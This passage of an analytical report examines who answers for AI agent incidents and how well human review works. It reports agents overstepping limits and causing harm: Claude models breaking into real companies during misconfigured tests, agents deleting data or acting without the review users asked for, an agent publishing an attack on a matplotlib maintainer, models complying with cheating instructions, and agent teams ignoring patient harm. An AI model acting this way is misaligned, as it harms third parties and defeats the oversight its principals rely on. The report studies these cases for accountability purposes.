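"User error" also doesn't specify which user was at fault. The engineer who gave Kiro the task may not be the person who set up the role, and Amazon identifies neither. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set an 80% weekly-use goal and was tracking adoption. If the engineer was under pressure to use Kiro, with permissions someone else had configured, blaming that engineer would create a moral crumple zone. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, the blame would shift toward whoever let the agent work without review.

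Amazon attributed the outage to a user, but it responded by changing what any user can do alone. It confirms one new rule, mandatory peer review for production access.

A further rule is disputed and relates to a different set of events, four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week of March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference.

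Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the retail incidents involved AI, and that in that incident an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, this was the older kind of chatbot mistake, in which a person acts on wrong information.

NDTV cites a Business Insider report that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset", under which engineers need two reviews before changing any of 335 critical retail systems. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the reviews apply to all changes, including those made without AI. Amazon denies the press report that it requires senior sign-off for AI-assisted work, so there isn't enough support for other organizations to cite that requirement as an established Amazon rule.

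### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

On February 9, 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, apparently run by an OpenClaw agent, submitted a change to matplotlib, the Python charting library. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement for a task labeled as a good first issue. The agent's operator later explained that its task was to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator had put it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer who handled the submission, reported these details in a follow-up post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

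Shambaugh closed the request on February 11 because of matplotlib's ban on autonomous agents. PC Gamer notes that the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. Manita and Amari write that the post named Shambaugh in its title and accused him of being insecure and protecting his territory.

The agent harmed someone who had never chosen to use it. The harm grew when the news site Ars Technica covered the affair with quotations that the maintainer, Shambaugh, says he never wrote (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them, and Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot made them up because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it. An ordinary checking rule covers this second failure well, since an editor could have compared the quotations with the blog before publishing.

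Matplotlib's safeguard, human review of the submission, kept the agent's code out of the project. But only the operator could control what the agent published elsewhere, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

At first, people could blame only an account name. The operator has since come forward, but anonymously, so nobody can hold that person to account in practice. It's also unclear how much the agent did on its own initiative. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points out that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as AI. If the operator asked for the post, that person is more to blame morally, but Shambaugh still doesn't know who it is.

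Matplotlib needed no new rule to close the request. The same account's submission to SymPy two days later prompted the amendment that failed there.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's disclosures concern safety tests rather than office work, but they are relevant because the company tried to work out how much the setup was at fault and how much its models were.

In a security exercise, Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The test environment was meant to have no internet connection, and the prompts described it that way, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. Some of them then broke into real organizations' systems. One obtained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data, and another published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

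Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) lists the missing safeguards. Neither the company nor the contractor that built the tests had properly checked for internet connections beforehand, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The models also lacked the security filters that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this account, the models acted on false information about where they were.

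In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and disclosed a fourth incident. A closer investigation found that the models had shown biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

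The researchers reached this view partly by restarting the models from points partway through the recorded runs and changing one piece of evidence at a time. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

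They also gave different models the same simulated scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, so the outcome depended partly on the model. Anthropic believes the setup mattered too, and that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

This is why the setup and the model are both causes. When a fire needs both a gas leak and a spark, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each one caused, but it does make sense to fix both. If a company fixed only the connection, the model could still act recklessly the next time someone misconfigured a test.

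Others put more weight on the setup. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for AI tests, because the same contractor built all four tests. That Anthropic was judging its own product is a reason for caution, but its second explanation is less flattering to the product than its first. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

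The new rules address the setup and the model separately. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, outside testers are to isolate security tests by default, verify the isolation before each test and monitor runs live. Prompts should tell a model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If the designers are wrong about the environment, the instruction still applies, but a false description can mislead the model. For the models, Anthropic added pre-release tests for this kind of conduct and is expanding its alignment training.

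### How the four parts of the tool framing fare

| Incident | Check before the action | Part played by design | Who answered for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Required by instruction, but the agent didn't comply | No separation of test and live data | The vendor |
| Yue's inbox | Required by instruction, but the agent apparently lost it | Compaction could drop a restriction | The user |
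| Kiro | Reportedly none | Disputed | An unnamed "user", according to Amazon |
| matplotlib | Human review of the code, none of the blog post | Unclear | An anonymous operator |
| Anthropic's tests | None | Faults in both the test environment and the models | Anthropic |

The status claim holds in all five incidents. Only Replit could offer a refund, though its agent could produce words of remorse. Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a pattern of behavior that it wants to train away, even though the word might seem to suggest that a model can be blamed. In July, the company wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

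The neutrality claim is the weakest. Yue meant well and took some care, but a design choice still seems to have kept her instruction from working. Anthropic's comparison of models is stronger evidence against the claim, because the scenario and instructions were the same and only the model differed.

How well the attribution rule works depends on whether anyone can tell who controlled the agent. It fits Yue's case but is much less informative in Amazon's, where "user" could mean the engineer or whoever set the permissions, and it is almost useless to Shambaugh. An organization that wants the rule to work needs to name a person for each agent in advance, as Millersville requires.

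The assumption that a person reviews an agent's actions before they take effect did not always hold. Lemkin and Yue had both explicitly asked to see changes first, but their agents acted without review. Matplotlib's review worked because only a maintainer can merge code, whether or not the agent follows instructions.

### The case for ordinary access limits

A defender of the tool framing can reply that most of this harm had familiar causes and remedies. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar writes for the security company Sophos that the fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The incidents largely support this. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records, and an agent without permission to delete couldn't have emptied Yue's inbox. A role with narrower permissions would have stopped Kiro, and a sealed test environment would have kept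 Claude away from real companies. An organization could take all of these measures without deciding what an agent is.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports a similar deletion. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and erased the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He could have set Claude Code to ask for permission before acting.

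The defense is persuasive about how to prevent harm, but access limits help least when the task itself requires the dangerous access. The matplotlib agent was already isolated, but this protected only its operator's data. It needed to post text online to do its job, and that was also how it did the harm. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions online.

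People also make mistakes when they set an agent's limits, as they did with access controls at Amazon and in Anthropic's tests. That is a reason to want a second barrier, whether a reviewer or a better-behaved model.

The defense also saves only part of the tool framing because, like Nadella's proposals, it can keep the attribution rule but drops the review assumption. An acceptable-use policy that only tells staff to check AI output would not have produced any of those controls. Someone would still have to decide which databases an agent can access and whether it may delete anything.

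### Why these incidents give no failure rate

Selected incidents like these can't show how often agents fail. Anthropic's figures come closest to a rate, but they don't provide one. Its July review found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006. That total counts runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, and the search missed the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The 80% figure for Mythos 5 comes from a scenario that researchers built to reproduce the problem. A hospital or a delivery firm can't learn from these figures how often its own agent will fail. To find out, it would have to record uneventful runs as well as failures, and check some of the uneventful ones for unnoticed damage.

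## Experiments and usage data on human review and blame

Unlike incidents, experiments can measure how often human review fails. When researchers plant the errors, they know the total and can count the ones people missed.

### How well clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was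 wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Those drops probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures. The experiment also used no real AI, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. It does show that expertise isn't enough protection, since even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

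Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had physicians check a language model's answers against their sources, which is closer to what many AI policies require. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the model's answer with citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

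In 48 cases, however, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. This is a problem for any policy that relies on verification, because the physicians who changed their answers had looked at the sources and still ended up wrong.

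The numbers are small, and the misleading citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

A randomized trial of pathologists had more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, in random order. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those 32 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

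But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Twelve out of 120 is 10%, which is a better measure of how well they checked the AI's work than the 0.6%. The pathologists would presumably have misdiagnosed some of the 120 anyway because they were hard cases, so the rate of harm must have been higher among the cases they would have got right alone.

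The two kinds of figure measure different things. The number of patients an AI harms depends on how often it is wrong and how often people then follow it. A hospital with a very accurate AI can have few bad outcomes even if its reviewers catch almost none of its errors, and it may discover that review is failing only when an update makes the AI worse.

All of these clinicians answered questions about one patient at a time, in a field they had trained in. Checking an agent's work is often harder. An employee might have to repeat the delivery agent's search to confirm that it picked the right customers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

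### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on approvals come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

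Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight. That is plausible, especially since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a person can easily watch it. It is less plausible for the longest turns, which by January ran for more than 45 minutes.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. And the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

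Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests are harmless. A reviewer who reads each one closely and catches every bad one will approve 98%, while a reviewer who clicks without reading will approve 100%. An auditor who saw only the approval rates could hardly tell them apart. Most of Claude Code's requests are probably for routine commands, so careful review would also produce a high approval rate.

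The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they do read some of what it shows them. Rejections of plans and commands aren't directly comparable, though, because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, and taste has little bearing on a request to run a command.

An auditor needs to know what share of bad requests reviewers catch. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study that didn't reveal its real purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

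That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. A more serious problem is that the low overall rate may not apply to workplaces, because the testers were in an environment set up for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests. In auto mode, a separate AI check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. In one real case at the company, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check blocked the attempt.

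Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one. Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

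On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, including one for teams, unless someone had already chosen another setting. An employer whose policy requires a person to approve every action could have started breaking that policy that day without anyone deciding to. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Wharton's warning about products that determine when to ask for consent also applies here.

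### A worked example of what review achieves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the delivery firm's agent takes 100 steps to notify customers and update their records, and each step has a 0.5% chance of an error, regardless of what happened at the other steps. The chance that every step goes right is 0.995^100, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one error.

If an employee reviews every step and catches 60% of errors, the chance that a given step goes wrong and the employee misses it is 40% of 0.5%, or 0.2%. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one error gets through is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, which is less than half the risk without review.

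If each check takes 30 seconds, the employee spends 50 minutes on every run. On average, the agent makes 0.5 errors per run and the employee catches 0.3, so the firm pays for nearly three hours of checking per error caught. That is worth the money if the error would have sent a confidential price list to a customer, but not if it was a misspelled street name.

The result depends heavily on how well the employee keeps paying attention:

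| Share of errors that review catches | Chance that at least one gets through |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39% |
| 13.6% throughout, the rate in Anthropic's tester study | 35% |
| 60% for the first 20 steps, then 10% | 33% |
| 60% throughout | 18% |

An employee who tires after 20 steps spends the same 50 minutes on review as one who stays alert, but removes much less of the risk. The row with Anthropic's figure is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands rather than ordinary mistakes.

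The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated, which is often false for agents. If the customer search returns the wrong list, every later email goes to the wrong person. Suppose this happens in one run out of 200 and nothing else goes wrong. The average error rate per step is still about 0.5%, but 99.5% of runs are now perfect and the rest send up to 100 wrong emails each.

Reviewing each email separately may not help much with that kind of failure. If each email looks fine on its own, an employee who misses the problem in the first will probably miss it in the hundredth. Checking the list once, before any email goes out, would take a few minutes and help far more. An employee's mistakes can also be linked to the agent's, as when both rely on the same outdated record.

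The firm could instead have the employee review only the steps that nobody can undo. Suppose a run has five of these, and the employee spends three minutes on each and catches 90% of the errors. Those 15 minutes of review cut the chance of an irreversible mistake from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The other 95 steps go unreviewed and have a 38% chance of containing an error, so this arrangement makes sense only if someone checks them later and fixes what they find.

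In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Careful review would be practical for the delivery agent if its rate were that low, but an agent whose main job is to send email takes irreversible actions all day.

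### How delegation changes what people ask for

Making users answer for their agents works best if people ask an agent to do only what they would be willing to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025) that whether people limit themselves this way depends on how they give the instruction.

In the first of the article's four main studies, 597 people did a task that gave them a reason to lie. They saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each 1 reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to report the rolls themselves and the rest to have a machine do it, using one of three methods to instruct the machine.

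| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each die result | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of being explicit. A person who cheats by writing rules has to state that a 2 should become a 6, while a person using the dial can ask for profit and leave the cheating to the machine.

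An office agent also works from goals. A manager at the delivery firm might hesitate to write "refuse refunds that customers are owed" but not "keep refund costs down this month". If the agent then refuses valid claims, a policy can hold the manager responsible for the outcome, but it will be hard to prove what the manager wanted. A firm could reduce the problem by recording instructions and requiring any goal about money to state its limits.

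The 15% figure shouldn't be applied directly to offices, because people usually instruct an office agent in ordinary language. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a machine and a human assistant, and about 25% of the instructions called for some cheating, close to the result for explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, participants intended machines to declare an average of 83% of their income and human assistants to declare 85%.

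When told to cheat fully, human assistants complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Few AI policies mention the safeguard of an employee who refuses to send a misleading letter, and a firm can lose that safeguard by having an AI agent send the letter instead.

The researchers also tested warnings in the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction. This suggests that employers should name the specific conduct they want an agent to avoid. However, the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. The findings about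 people should stay relevant longer, although the participants were playing for cents and had no employer, customers or reputation to consider.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, and it is unclear whether any of them checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

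In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

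Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task, where those behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The analysis also relied on a language model to read the transcripts and classify the behavior.

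Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't bring the teams back to the standard of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with two of the models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager agent write a document setting out what safety required and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought the teams close to the single agent's results in nearly every case. A safety lead alone often worked, but the document alone gave only a modest and inconsistent improvement. In separate tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on the one model with a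 clear gap under both neutral and business-first instructions.

The study had no human participants, so its results don't apply directly to human workplaces where everybody is responsible and nobody checks. They apply directly only to organizations that run teams of agents, and so far only to teams of Claude models. Each team consisted of copies of one model, which had learned in training to stay within an assigned task. Employees have different skills, talk over lunch and worry about being blamed, and any of these could make them better or worse at catching a shared problem.

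### Whom mock jurors blame

Most experiments on blame concern doctors who use AI and make the final decision themselves. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study in NEJM AI in which 652 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed and 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had done and what participants knew about its accuracy. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

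| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants were harshest on radiologists who had overruled an AI that turned out to be right. Lead author Michael Bernstein warns that overruling a correct AI could leave a radiologist worse off than missing the same abnormality without AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, its agreement did not clearly help the radiologist unless participants also knew how rarely the AI was wrong.

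An employee who approves an agent's mistake is in roughly the situation described in the second row. If people judge employees as these participants judged radiologists, the reviewer would get about as much blame as someone who had made the mistake alone, and could therefore become a moral crumple zone.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found similar results for treatment decisions in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it. On average, American adults rated accepting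 it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74.

That comparison doesn't isolate the AI's influence, because a doctor who rejects the standard recommendation also gives unusual treatment. Holding the treatment constant is a fairer test. American adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. The AI's agreement seems to make the same decision look a little better.

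These judgments give reviewers a reason to go along with AI. A radiologist who expects to be blamed for overruling it has a motive to defer even when their own reading is right. None of the experiments tested whether doctors respond this way.

A radiologist's workflow can affect how much people blame them for a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of an independent first reading from that of looking twice, and Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability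 perception* notes that it didn't explore the reasons for people's judgments.

A hospital might adopt double reading for that reason, but a practice that protects a radiologist in court does not necessarily protect the patient. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. The extra reading also takes time, which a busy hospital may not provide.

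In all of these blame studies, participants individually read short written cases. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, and a manager deciding on discipline knows the employee. The doctors also made the final decision, whereas an employee may learn what an agent did only after it has acted. None of these studies varied whether the AI was called a tool or an agent, so they can't show whether the word "tool" in a policy makes people blame the user more.

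### Testing a revised policy directly

None of the studies above compares an organization's old AI policy with a revised one. Anthropic's tester study comes closest, but it compared human approval with an automated check, without changing any written rule.

An employer could run such a test itself. It could randomly assign some departments to keep a general instruction to check AI output, and others to follow a rule that lists which actions need approval and gives reviewers time to check them. After telling staff that tests would occur, it could plant harmless errors among the agents' requests, such as an email addressed to a dummy account, and count how many each group caught. It should also count the minutes spent and the real mistakes employees reported, since a rule that helps reviewers catch more errors might also discourage people from admitting them.

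If staff caught 14% of planted errors under the old rule, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, the employer would need roughly 130 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would need more in practice, because people in the same department share habits. A large hospital system could run a test that size within a few months, but a parish with two employees would have to rely on someone else's results.
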